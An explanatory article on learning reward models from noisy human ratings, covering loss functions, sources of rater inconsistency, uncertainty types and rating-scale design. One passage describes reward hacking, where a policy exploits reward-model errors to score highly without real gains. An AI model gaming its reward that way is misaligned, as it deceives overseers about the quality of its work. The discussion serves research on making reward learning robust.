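# Noise and inconsistency in human ratings as uncertainty in reward learning

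## How a reward is learned from human ratings

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to maximise the total reward over time. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but many other tasks have no such number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it is unclear how to write "well scrambled" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

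The alternative is to learn the reward from people's judgements. Christiano and colleagues showed people two short clips and asked which was better. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed one clip at a time and asked for a rating on a scale such as "very bad", "bad", "ok", "good", "very good". Ratings can show that two clips are both bad, whereas a comparison records only which is better. However, Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because they found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. The same person may rate a clip "ok" in the morning and "good" in the afternoon, and anyone fitting a reward to such ratings has to decide how to interpret the inconsistency.

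### The learning loop

Take a simulated two-legged robot that should learn to walk. Its state is a list of joint angles, speeds and the tilt of its body; its action is a set of forces at the joints. At first it flails on the floor. Learning then goes round a loop:

1. The agent acts. The current policy moves the robot, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. A person rates. The program cuts out short segments, plays each as a video clip of a second or two, and the person picks one of the ordered labels, or rating classes. For the robot these run from 0 ("very bad") through 1 ("bad"), 2 ("ok") and 3 ("good") to 4 ("very good").
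3. The program fits a reward model, a learned function (usually a neural network) that predicts the reward of each state and action, so that its predictions agree with the ratings.
4. The program trains the policy on the reward model's output, as if that output were the true reward. Any standard algorithm will do here; *Performance Optimization of Ratings-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists PPO, A2C and SAC, three widely used ones.

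The steps can run at the same time, with new behaviour sent to the rater while the policy is still training. They can also run once, on a fixed collection of rated clips.

The person rates a whole segment, while the reward model outputs a reward for every step in it. The segment's return is the sum of these rewards, sometimes with later ones discounted. If the reward model gives four successive steps 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the return is 1.2. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, it is 0.2 + 0.45 + 0.324 + 0.073, or about 1.05. A high return should go with a high rating. The rating does not show which step earned it, so the reward model has to learn from many segments that, for example, a stumble kept the robot from being rated "good".

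Ratings cover very little of what the agent does. In one set of runs by White and colleagues, a simulated walker trained for 4 million steps on 1,000 ratings of 50-step segments. A program supplied the ratings, which covered at most 50,000 steps, or 1.25% of the total. The 20 people in their user study gave about 14 ratings a minute, or about 420 in a half-hour session. The policy therefore learns from the reward model's extrapolation for nearly all of its training, and an error in a single rating can spread to many unrated steps.

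### Predicting a class and predicting a number

Training fits the reward model by reducing a loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions match the ratings. Two losses are relevant here, and both are based on likelihood, the probability that a model gives to the observed data.

Suppose the model assigns one clip of the robot a probability of 0.05 for "very bad", 0.10 for "bad", 0.20 for "ok", 0.50 for "good" and 0.15 for "very good". If the rater picks "good", the likelihood of that rating is 0.50, and the cross-entropy loss is its negative logarithm, −ln 0.50 = 0.69. If the rater had picked "bad" instead, the loss would have been −ln 0.10 = 2.30. Over many ratings the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add, so minimizing the total cross-entropy maximizes the likelihood of all the ratings. White and colleagues fit their reward model with this loss in a method called rating-based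 reinforcement learning (RbRL). RbRL derives the class probabilities from where a segment's return lies between rating boundaries, the values at which the most likely class changes.

Mean squared error treats the rating as a number. If the model predicts 2.6 and the rater gives 3, the squared error is 0.4² = 0.16; had the rater given 1, it would be 1.6² = 2.56. The loss is the average of these over all ratings. It is a likelihood in disguise. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, set out the step: assume that the observed number y equals the prediction f plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is then

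$$\frac{(y-f)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 .$$

If σ is fixed and the same for every rating, only the squared error is left to minimise. Using plain mean squared error therefore assumes that every rating is equally noisy.

Unlike cross-entropy, squared error takes the order of the ratings into account. If a rater calls a clip "good" (3), predicting "very good" (4) is a smaller mistake than predicting "bad" (1). Wu, White and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings*, object that cross-entropy fails to reflect this. Suppose the rating is 3 and two models each give class 3 a probability of 0.10. The first puts 0.80 on class 4 and 0.05 each on classes 1 and 2, while the second puts 0.80 on class 1 and 0.05 each on classes 2 and 4. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the class that the rater chose, so it is 2.30 for both models. The average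 predicted class is 3.65 for the first model and 1.40 for the second, which gives squared errors of 0.42 and 2.56.

The objection holds for the loss taken alone, but RbRL recovers some of the order because it computes all the class probabilities by comparing a single return with ordered boundaries. Squared error treats the step from "bad" to "ok" as exactly as large as the step from "good" to "very good", though nothing guarantees that raters space the classes evenly. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) uses only the order of the classes. It draws one segment from each class, ranks the segments by predicted return, and penalises the gap between rank and class. Its theoretical guarantees for this loss assume that the rater sorted the segments without any noise.

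### Four things called noise

Real raters do not sort clips that cleanly. In a study by Kharyal and colleagues, eight people rated clips of simulated robots and chose to use between 4 and 12 rating classes. They often gave different ratings to clips with similar returns under the task's built-in reward. At least four different things are called noise in ratings, and each needs a different treatment. The invented example below shows ratings from three people who each watched three clips of the walking robot twice.

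| Clip | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: slow, steady walk | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| B: walk with one stumble | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 2, 2 |
| C: fast, lurching run | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| D: hop on one leg | none | none | none |

Rating noise is variation in the scores when the same rater rates the same clip more than once. Rater 1, for example, gave clip B a 2 and then a 3. With more viewings, the average of Rater 1's scores for the clip would stabilize.

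Rater bias is a stable tendency in how one person rates. Rater 2 scores every clip one class above rater 1, and more viewings would not close that gap. This leniency does little harm if the program records who gave each rating. It does harm when different people rate different clips. If rater 2 had seen only C and rater 1 only B, a lurching run and a stumbling walk would have received almost the same rating. The tendency can also change over a session, as when a rater grows stricter or tires. This change is called rater drift, and a program that ignores the order of the ratings will treat it as rating noise.

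Rater 3 is perfectly consistent but disagrees with the other two, rating a fast run "very good" and a slow walk "bad". Shifting these ratings up or down the scale cannot turn them into rater 1's, because the order of the clips is reversed. Most likely, rater 3 wants speed and the others want stability. Averaging hides this disagreement. Over all six ratings, clip A averages 2.67 and clip C 2.33, which looks like near indifference, although each rater put at least two classes between those clips. We cannot tell from the table alone whether the raters differ in values, because a rater who misunderstood the instructions would produce the same numbers. White and colleagues suspected misunderstanding when some participants in their study did very poorly. One person's ratings trained a simulated runner to a final reward below −10, where most others ended above 20.

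Clip D has no ratings. Two reward models could fit the ratings of clips A to C equally well and still assign hopping very different returns, one typical of "bad" and the other of "very good". This uncertainty comes from missing ratings rather than inconsistent raters, and a few ratings of hopping would remove most of it.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Statisticians sort uncertainty into two kinds that cut across these four. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example of each. The uncertainty about a coin toss is aleatoric, because heads and tails are equally likely and no study of coins will improve the forecast. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary can remove it. For a reward model, aleatoric uncertainty comes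 from variation in the ratings themselves and remains however well the program fits the model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data to determine the model, and more data reduces it.

Clip B shows aleatoric uncertainty and clip D shows epistemic uncertainty. Bias and disagreement are harder to classify. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that whether uncertainty is irreducible depends on the model's inputs, because two classes that overlap on one feature may separate cleanly when a second is added. The rater's identity is such a feature. If the model's only input is the segment, the six ratings of clip A are scatter with a standard deviation of 1.25, which is more than a whole class. Adding the rater's identity as an input removes this scatter, because each rater gave clip A the same rating every time. For clip B, the standard deviation is 0.75, with 30% of the variance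 coming from rating noise and 70% from differences between raters.

A figure for aleatoric uncertainty means little unless the reader knows what it includes. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats the spread among several human annotations of the same state and action as aleatoric uncertainty, and the disagreement among an ensemble of separately trained networks as epistemic uncertainty. If the annotations come from different people, the aleatoric figure will include differences in leniency and conflicting values as well as noise.

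Noise is homoscedastic if it has the same size for every segment and heteroscedastic if its size differs between segments. Kendall and Gal give the example of a program that estimates distance from a photograph. Its estimates can have low uncertainty for a textured scene but should have very high uncertainty for a blank wall. The noise in the table is heteroscedastic, because the raters repeat their ratings exactly on clips A and C but waver on B, where the stumble makes the clip hard to judge. A homoscedastic model would spread B's noise evenly over all three. Kendall and Gal also warn that a model of aleatoric uncertainty alone cannot identify inputs unlike its training data, so even a perfect model of how raters waver would not flag clip D.

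### When every rating counts as exact

Suppose a rater means to mark a clip of the robot thrashing on its back as "very bad" but hits "very good" by mistake. If the reward model gives "very good" a probability of 0.01 for that clip, the rating adds 4.61 to the cross-entropy loss. A rating predicted with probability 0.95 adds only 0.05, so the mistake adds as much loss as about 90 such ratings. A flexible network can reduce this loss by learning to reward thrashing. Christiano and colleagues guarded against this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time.

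Training the policy then compounds the reward model's errors, because training favours whatever behaviour the model scores highest. If a hundred behaviours have equal true quality, and their predicted returns have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the one with the highest prediction will be overrated by about 1.25 on average, or 2.5 standard deviations. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, describe this result in language models, where it is known as reward hacking. The policy exploits the reward model's errors and earns high scores without any real gain in quality. They add that a reward model that outputs a single number offers no principled way to tell a well-supported score from a guess. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point by treating the true reward as a hidden quantity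 with a probability distribution, so that maximising its expected value is not enough when its variance is large.

Inconsistent ratings do not always ruin the outcome. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human feedback ranged from half as efficient as error-free feedback to equally efficient, and was better on one task. Kharyal and colleagues found only a small gap between training their method on people's ratings and on simulated ones, though their study had only eight people and two tasks. The effect of inconsistency seems to depend on the task, the raters and the loss, which is a reason to estimate it from the ratings instead of assuming a figure.

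In June 2025 Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on cross-entropy and mean squared error together. Each objective has an uncertainty parameter λ, learned during training, and a larger λ gives that objective less weight. They write that this design "captures the inherent uncertainty in human decision-making". However, their experiments used synthetic ratings, which a program computed by comparing known rewards with fixed boundaries. These ratings therefore included neither one rater's inconsistency nor differences in preference between raters. It is unclear whether two weights, shared by every segment and every rater, can represent the variability of human judgement.

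## Why people give the same behaviour different ratings

The causes of variability in human judgement determine whether any set of weights can represent it. Some causes produce errors that average out over many ratings, while others push every rating in the same direction. Psychologists have studied inconsistent ratings for decades, but mostly with tones, payments and questionnaires, so estimates of how large each effect is for clips of a walking robot are partly guesswork.

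### Limited precision

Most people can tell which of two slightly different tones is higher. But when they hear one tone from a set of ten and have to give its number, they make many mistakes, even if they can tell every neighbouring pair apart. Psychologists call this numbering task absolute identification. It resembles rating a clip, because the person has to place one item at a time on a scale.

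*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) collects measurements of how much information people can convey in this task. Perfect identification of two equally likely items conveys one bit, of four items two bits, and of eight items three. People reach about 2.3 bits for pitch and 2.2 for loudness, or roughly five levels each, and 1.7 bits for saltiness, or roughly three levels. Most other attributes fall between 1.5 and 3.5 bits, or 3 to 11 levels. Adding items to the set soon stops increasing the information conveyed, and spacing them further apart barely helps. In one experiment, widening the range of tones from 420–563 Hz to 363–652 Hz had almost no effect on people's confusions.

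People make more errors in the middle of the scale than at the ends, largely because an error on the smallest or largest item can go in only one direction. In ratings, this would make the noise heteroscedastic, with scores varying more around "ok" than around "very bad". One-directional errors would also bias the averages. If a rater can only err downwards on a "very good" clip, the clip's average stays below 4 however often they rate it.

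A clip of a robot varies in speed, balance and style at once, so a rater may be able to use more classes than the limits for a single attribute suggest. However, people find it easier to tell items apart than to label them consistently, which would help explain why Christiano and colleagues got more consistent answers from comparisons than from scores.

### The clips that came before

Answers in absolute identification also depend on the previous item. A loud tone that follows a quiet one tends to get too low a number, as if it were closer to the quiet tone than it is. Items further back have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues know of no experiment of this kind without strong effects of order. They also describe a study by Ward and Lockhead in which people identified the lengths of lines, and their answers shifted further toward the previous line when the lines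 were dimmer and shown more briefly.

Participants in such experiments usually learn the right answer after each trial, which causes some of the pull. When Ward and Lockhead removed the lines and had people guess, the guesses still leaned towards the answer just announced. People rating robot clips get no such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them. Stewart and colleagues attribute the pull to people judging only the difference from the previous item. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents evidence against that account. On either view, each rating should correlate with the clip before it. Like rater drift, this correlation can be detected only if the program keeps the order of the ratings.

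The whole range of clips matters too. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, sets out range-frequency theory, which describes a rating as a compromise between two positions:

$$J_i = wR_i + (1-w)F_i .$$

Here R is item i's position in the range, from 0 for the lowest item in the context to 1 for the highest. F is its rank among the items, also scaled from 0 to 1. The weight w sets how much R counts relative to F, and the rater scales the judgement J to fit the available labels.

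In Parducci's experiment, people turned over cards and rated each payoff from 1 ("very dissatisfying") to 7 ("very satisfying"). One group's payoffs ranged from 1 to 21 cents, with large payoffs more common. The other group's ranged from 7 to 27 cents, with small payoffs more common. Both groups averaged 14 cents per card, but the first group's mean rating was 4.5 and the second's was 3.4. With w = 0.5, the theory predicts 4.5 and 3.5.

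The same arithmetic can lower a clip's rating even when the clip hasn't changed. Suppose a rater labels clips "bad" (0), "neutral" (1) or "good" (2) and cares only about how far the robot walks. Early in training, the rater watches nine clips, in which the robot walks 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 metres. For the 6-metre clip, R = 6/8 = 0.75. Seven of the other eight clips are worse, so F = 7/8 = 0.875. With w = 0.5, J is 0.81. On the scale from 0 to 2 that is 1.63, which rounds to "good".

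Then the agent improves, and the rater watches eight more clips, of 9, 10, 11, 11, 12, 13, 14 and 15 metres. When the 6-metre clip comes up again, R = 6/15 = 0.40 and F = 7/16 = 0.44. J is now 0.42, or 0.84 on the scale, which rounds to "neutral". If the rater had forgotten the early clips and compared this one only with the eight new ones, R and F would both be 0 and the label would be "bad".

This rater has no random error. They would give the clip the same rating if they saw it twice within one phase of training, and their ratings would conflict only between phases. Average ratings are also a poor guide to progress. Parducci calculates that replacing half of the 21-cent payoffs with 30-cent ones would lower the group's mean satisfaction from 4.5 to 4.0, because the better payoffs would make all the others look worse.

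*Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* describes two alternatives to range-frequency theory. In adaptation-level theory, judgements depend on the average of the context. In inferred distribution theory, people imagine a normal distribution based on the average and the endpoints, then judge ranks within it. All three theories imply that people will rate the 6-metre clip lower as the agent improves.

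MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, when they asked online workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. After every step, the workers gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward). The dog behaved badly, acceptably or well for two rounds. Then, in every case, it took the same acceptable but indirect route in the third. The mean feedback on the first step of that round was 9.8 after bad behaviour, −18.3 after acceptable behaviour and −10.8 after good behaviour.

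The workers may not have been making mistakes. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that such feedback resembles the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the average value of what the agent usually does. An action worth 5 has an advantage of +3 when the agent usually achieves 2, and −1 when it usually achieves 6. If so, the feedback is consistent as a measure of improvement, and the error is to treat it as a measure of absolute quality. The workers were teaching a dog, though, and someone judging finished clips may have less reason to reward progress. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states only that earlier context might influence isolated ratings of episodes.

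Context can also change the order of the clips, which range-frequency theory leaves intact within any one context. Wedell and Pettibone (1999), in *Preference and the Contextual Basis of Ideals in Judgment and Choice*, varied the range of eye gaps and nose widths in drawings of faces. People's ratings of width shifted as the theory predicts, but their ratings of pleasantness reversed order, as if their ideal face had moved towards the average of the faces they had seen. Similarly, a rater who has watched only crouching gaits might come to like a slight crouch, and adjusting the rating boundaries would not undo that change in preference.

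### Shifting standards

In 1979 Howard and colleagues studied a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Afterwards the participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, although in interviews they called the programme beneficial. According to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021), Howard's group proposed that the participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed. Howard's group called this response shift. Vanier and colleagues define it as any change in observed scores that is not fully explained by a change in the quality being measured.

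Raters can recalibrate their scale after a new experience. A patient might rate chronic back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable, then rate the same pain 3 after a kidney stone changes their idea of the worst pain. In range-frequency theory, the top of the patient's range has moved. If the score depended only on the range, the kidney stone would have to be two-thirds worse than the worst pain the patient had previously imagined. Someone who rates robot clips might recalibrate in the same way after seeing the first fluent run.

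Raters can also change which qualities they judge. A rater who began by caring about speed may, after watching many falls, start to care about balance. This changes the order in which they rank the clips, whereas recalibration only shifts the ratings. People can also change what they compare against. *Response shifting* summarises a study of cancer patients in which the reference group changed between interviews in 152 of 342 pairs of answers. In most of the first answers, patients compared their condition with how it had been before the diagnosis.

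To measure the shift, Howard and colleagues added a "then-test", in which participants rated, after the programme, how dogmatic they had been before it. The gap between this rating and the original one estimates the shift. However, Vanier and colleagues note that people who expect to have improved may misremember their earlier selves as worse than they were. Ratings of recorded behaviour largely avoid this problem because the rater can watch the early clip again.

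*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies of response shift in health questionnaires. Of these, 130 detected response shift at least once, but only 793 of the 4,868 effects tested (16%) showed it. Most median effect sizes for recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations. If a rater's scores had a standard deviation of one class, that would be a shift of about a quarter of a class. This is smaller than the 0.79 of a class in the walking example, but it would move many clips near a boundary into a different class.

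Kharyal and colleagues cite response shift as a reason to let the rating classes change during training. Their method starts with several narrow classes for poor behaviour, merges them into one low class as the agent improves, and adds a class when behaviour falls outside the existing range. Adding a top class lets the rater score better clips higher without lowering the ratings of old ones, provided the rater keeps using the other labels as before.

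### Fatigue, inattention and practice

People who train an agent interactively give less and less feedback as training goes on. They may be getting tired, or, as MacGlashan and colleagues point out, the agent may already behave well and need less correction. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an experiment that helps to separate these explanations. The agent deliberately behaved worse whenever the feedback slowed, and the trainers responded with more of it. They cannot have been simply exhausted, although a sudden drop in performance may also regain the attention of a trainer who has become distracted.

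Inattention produces isolated large errors. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a person who twice rated the same language model reply, which only repeated the user's prompt. The person scored it 1 out of 100 one time and 47 the other, and they suspect that the person did not read carefully when giving the 47. Christiano and colleagues assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which fits such lapses better than it fits a drifting standard.

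Practice can make ratings less noisy. Stewart and colleagues report that extensive practice improves absolute identification only slightly and does not remove the advantage at the ends of the scale, though one study found a larger improvement. Fatigue may therefore add noise while practice removes some, so the noise level can look steady over a whole session even though both are affecting it. The behaviour being rated also changes during training, and *RLHF-Blender* (2023) notes that the quality of feedback can differ between the start of training and the point where the policy has settled. For example, raters may find it harder to rank two competent gaits than to tell flailing from crawling.

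### Preferences made on the spot, and answers without one

People may also rate the same behaviour differently because they have no view to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that many were essentially random. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this and later behavioural research to the people who rate language models. They use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who hold no opinion but want to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. One person in their data rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

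Slovic argued in 1995 that people often do not have a complete ranking of the options in their heads, and instead construct a preference when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. The person who rated a neutral reply about a celebrity's merits as a role model at 87 and later at 54 may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive.

Suppose a rater watching a clip of a robot's fast, lurching run thinks of speed 60% of the time and gives it a 4, and otherwise thinks of balance and gives it a 1. Repeated ratings would have a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 1.47, but they would cluster at 1 and 4 instead of forming a bell curve around the mean. A model fitted with squared error would predict about 2.8, which is close to "good", a rating this rater never gives the clip.

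How people are asked can affect which consideration most influences their answer. In 1971 Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals, in which people chose option A over option B but gave B the higher numerical rating. This is worse for reward learning than ordinary noise, because no single reward function can give A the higher return to match the choice and also give B the higher return to match the rating, however many answers the program collects. If the program pooled comparisons with ratings, the result would depend on how many of each there were.

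The wording of a request also affects its rating. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one person rated the harm of two similar requests for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. They attribute the gap to phrasing, though a slip of the slider could also explain it. The broader pattern in their data is more persuasive, because inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and vary with the prompt's content and phrasing.

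### Different readings of the question

One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third takes it to mean practical enough to act on. Each can apply their reading consistently, so asking the same rater the same question again doesn't reveal the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same label measures different things in different people. Rater 3 in the earlier table may similarly have read "good" as "fast".

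Raters who disagree may understand the question alike but value different things, or they may read the question differently. Finding out which requires comparing people or groups, or interviewing them about how they understood the instructions. One statistical approach, differential item functioning, checks whether groups answer an item differently even when they agree on the underlying quality. Separate reward models may make sense if raters value different things, but the instructions need rewriting if they read the question differently.

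### Weak preference or no preference

A random-utility model gives each option a fixed value and adds a random amount every time someone judges it. The person picks the option with the higher total, so their choices are less consistent when the two values are closer. If a rater chooses clip A over clip B 75% of the time, the logistic version of the model puts A ahead by ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 units of reward. If the rater chooses each clip half the time, the difference is zero. On this view, inconsistent choices show how weak a preference is, so it is reasonable to train on them.

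Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but object that the model cannot distinguish them from answers that express no preference. Someone who finds two gaits equally good and someone who has no idea how to judge a gait may both choose at random, and the model assigns the gaits a difference of zero in both cases. That zero reflects a judgement about the gaits only in the first case, because the second person was guessing.

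They also object that some variation in ratings depends on things a reward model should not learn, such as the order in which clips are shown. Suppose a rater always chooses clip A when it comes first and chooses at random when it comes second. If A comes first half the time, the rater picks it 75% of the time, as in the example above. If A comes first 80% of the time, the rater picks it 90% of the time and the estimated difference in reward doubles to 2.20, although neither the rater nor the clips have changed.

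Defenders of the standard approach reply that richer noise models can include parameters for each rater and each item. This works for order and wording if the data record them, but less well for missing opinions, because a rater with no opinion may give the same answers as one who is indifferent. Ghafouri and colleagues use the content being rated to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. They treat wildly different scores for a greeting as a sign of no opinion, and different scores for a contested question as a sign of a constructed preference. Their finding that all the inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes is therefore nearly true by definition. An "I don't know" button would give more direct evidence of missing opinions than any refinement of the noise model.

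They also argue that less consistent raters give systematically different scores. In a dataset of harm ratings, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts an average of 13 points higher on a 100-point scale than the less consistent half. Noise that is symmetric around a shared value would not produce this gap. However, someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale's upper limit could account for some of the gap. They leave open whether filtering or reweighting the less consistent raters would improve a reward model.

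### What averaging removes

Let each rating contain a random error with standard deviation σ and a shift b that all the ratings share. The mean of n ratings then has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} .$$

For the walking clip, the change of context gives b = 0.8 of a class, and σ = 0.8. Measured against the early standard, the typical error (the square root of this expression) is 1.13 classes with one rating, 0.89 with four and 0.82 with sixteen. More ratings cannot bring it below 0.80. The table applies this reasoning to each cause.

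| Cause | Averaging one rater's repeats | Averaging many raters |
|---|---|---|
| Limited precision | Error shrinks, except for a bias at the ends of the scale | Same |
| Previous clip | Error shrinks if the order varies | Error shrinks if each rater sees a different order |
| Range of clips seen | Shift remains if all repeats come in one phase | Shift remains if all raters see the same range |
| Recalibration | Mixes the old standard with the new | Shift remains if raters move in the same direction |
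| Lapses of attention | Error shrinks if lapses are symmetric | Same |
| Constructed preference | Settles on the mix of considerations that the wording suggests | Same, for that wording |
| No opinion | Settles on a number that reflects no view | May dilute the views of other raters |
| Different readings | Each rater's own reading remains | Settles on a blend that depends on who took part |

Shuffling the clips can turn some shared shifts into random error, because each clip then appears in many contexts. An experimenter with a fixed collection of clips can do this from the start. When the agent is still learning, people rate its early attempts before its best behaviour exists, so they see a narrower range of behaviour. Mixing old clips into later sessions adds ratings made in the wider context, but the first ratings still come from the narrower one.

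## Choosing a rating scale and measuring consistency

Before collecting feedback, an experimenter has to decide whether people should label single clips or pick the better of two, and how many labels to offer. These choices affect how fast people work and how consistent they are. Speed is easy to record, but measuring consistency requires people to judge some clips more than once.

### Fast ratings and slower comparisons

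White and colleagues tested ratings and comparisons on the same 20 people. Seven trained a simulated runner called Cheetah, seven trained Swimmer, and six taught a one-legged robot called Hopper to do a backflip. Each person spent 30 minutes labelling single clips "good" or "bad" and 30 minutes picking the better of two clips, in random order. The clips lasted one to two seconds.

Participants gave 14.03 ratings a minute but 8.7 comparisons. On Cheetah, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips often looked very similar. In questionnaires, participants described comparisons as more demanding and discouraging than ratings, though they liked the two methods equally.

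With two classes, a rating conveys at most one bit of information, the same as a comparison. The advantage of ratings in this study is therefore speed, which helps only if the faster answers are nearly as accurate. If an answer is wrong with probability p, and both answers are equally common, it conveys 1 − H(p) bits, where

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Error-free comparisons would convey 8.7 bits a minute. At 14.03 ratings a minute, ratings would convey the same amount with an error rate of about 7%. If people got 10% of comparisons wrong, ratings could have an error rate of about 17% and still convey as much information. White and colleagues left measuring consistency to future work, so nobody knows whether their participants' error rates were above or below these thresholds.

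On Cheetah and Swimmer, agents trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Ratings had a clearer lead among the best three of the seven participants on each task, but picking the best performers after seeing the results can exaggerate a difference. One of the researchers also trained each robot once with each method and did better with ratings. The backflip had no built-in reward to check against, so the researchers judged videos of the best results themselves.

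Ratings also cannot show which of two clips labelled "good" is better. White and colleagues suggest starting with ratings to learn roughly what good behaviour looks like, then switching to comparisons to refine it.

### When a distorted scale misleads

A rater may use a scale unevenly, so that equal differences in reward get unequal differences in rating. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analyze how much this harms learning. In a contextual bandit, the agent sees a state, takes one action and receives one reward. Ji and colleagues assume that a better action always gets a higher rating on average, but the average rating need not equal the true reward. In their main example, rewards run from 0 to 1 and an action with reward r gets an average rating of r².

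Under this distortion, actions worth 0 and 0.1 get average ratings of 0 and 0.01, so the gap between them shrinks tenfold. The number of ratings needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so telling the two actions apart takes about 100 times as many ratings if the noise stays the same. Near the top of the scale the distortion helps, because rewards of 0.8 and 0.9 become ratings of 0.64 and 0.81, which are further apart.

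In the worst case, the loss from choosing inferior actions after learning from n ratings shrinks no faster than n^(−1/4). With n unbiased comparisons, it shrinks at about n^(−1/2). Halving the loss then takes at least 16 times as many ratings but only about 4 times as many comparisons.

Ji and colleagues also prove that, in some cases, the expected loss of one algorithm never falls to zero, however many ratings it gets. The algorithm averages the ratings of each action and, if there are few of them, subtracts a penalty that depends on the variance of the noise. If the noise produces extreme values more often than a normal distribution does, a bad action with one or two lucky ratings can still score highest. The algorithm avoids this failure if it is given the full distribution of the noise, which is rarely realistic. However, the proof relies on unbounded noise. On a scale from 0 to 4, no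 lucky rating can exceed 4, so this failure is less of a threat to rating classes.

The advantage of comparisons depends on assuming that they are unbiased. When Ji and colleagues give comparisons the same bias as ratings, ratings can need fewer samples. For two actions with average ratings between 0 and 1, they prove that

$$\frac{n_{\text{ratings}}}{n_{\text{comparisons}}} < 0.25\,\sigma^2,$$

where σ² describes the size of the rating noise. With σ = 0.5, which is half the scale, ratings need less than a sixteenth as many samples.

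This result also depends on a generous assumption, but this one favours ratings. It is that the probability of choosing the better action is a logistic function of the difference in average rating. That difference cannot exceed 1, so people would pick the better action at most 73% of the time. Someone comparing a fluent walk with a fall would surely do better. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of comparisons that they are probably less biased and noisy than ratings. The inference is plausible but indirect, since an algorithm can succeed for other reasons.

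Their proofs also treat the rating itself as the reward. RbRL fits the rating boundaries to the data, so it can correct for some of the stretching and squeezing of the scale, as long as the rater keeps the clips in the right order.

People also disagree when they make comparisons. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared the judgments of trained experts and members of the public on 209 pairs of replies from a language model. Each group could call the first reply better than the second, worse or the same. The groups agreed on 70% of the pairs and gave opposite answers on 4.5%. On the rest, one group called the replies equal and the other preferred one of them. Nobody judged a pair twice, so differences between the groups can't be separated from inconsistency within them.

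### How many classes

To find a good number of rating classes, White and colleagues trained Cheetah with every number from two to eight, three times each. One of the researchers gave all the ratings. Training went better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. The researchers attribute the drop at eight to the difficulty of giving so many labels a clear meaning. This is consistent with the finding that people can identify only about five levels of a tone. However, the experiment used one expert rater and one task, and three runs per setting are too few to find the best number between three and seven.

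Adding classes to a rating scale reduces rounding error but can make raters noisier. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and a rater's impression of it has noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. Sorting the impression into n equally wide classes adds a rounding error with a variance of about 1/(12n²). The combined standard deviation is 0.139 with three classes, 0.115 with five and 0.106 with eight. Going from five classes to eight therefore reduces the error only a little, and the improvement disappears if the extra labels confuse the rater enough to raise the noise from 0.10 to 0.11.

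The number of classes can matter even when the rater makes no errors. In experiments with synthetic ratings, White and colleagues found that more classes helped a simulated walker but hurt a four-legged robot. They suspect the placement of the class boundaries caused this, because their program divided the full range of possible returns into equal parts. If an untrained robot reaches only the bottom fifth of that range, all its clips fall into the lowest of five classes, and the ratings can't distinguish better clips from worse ones.

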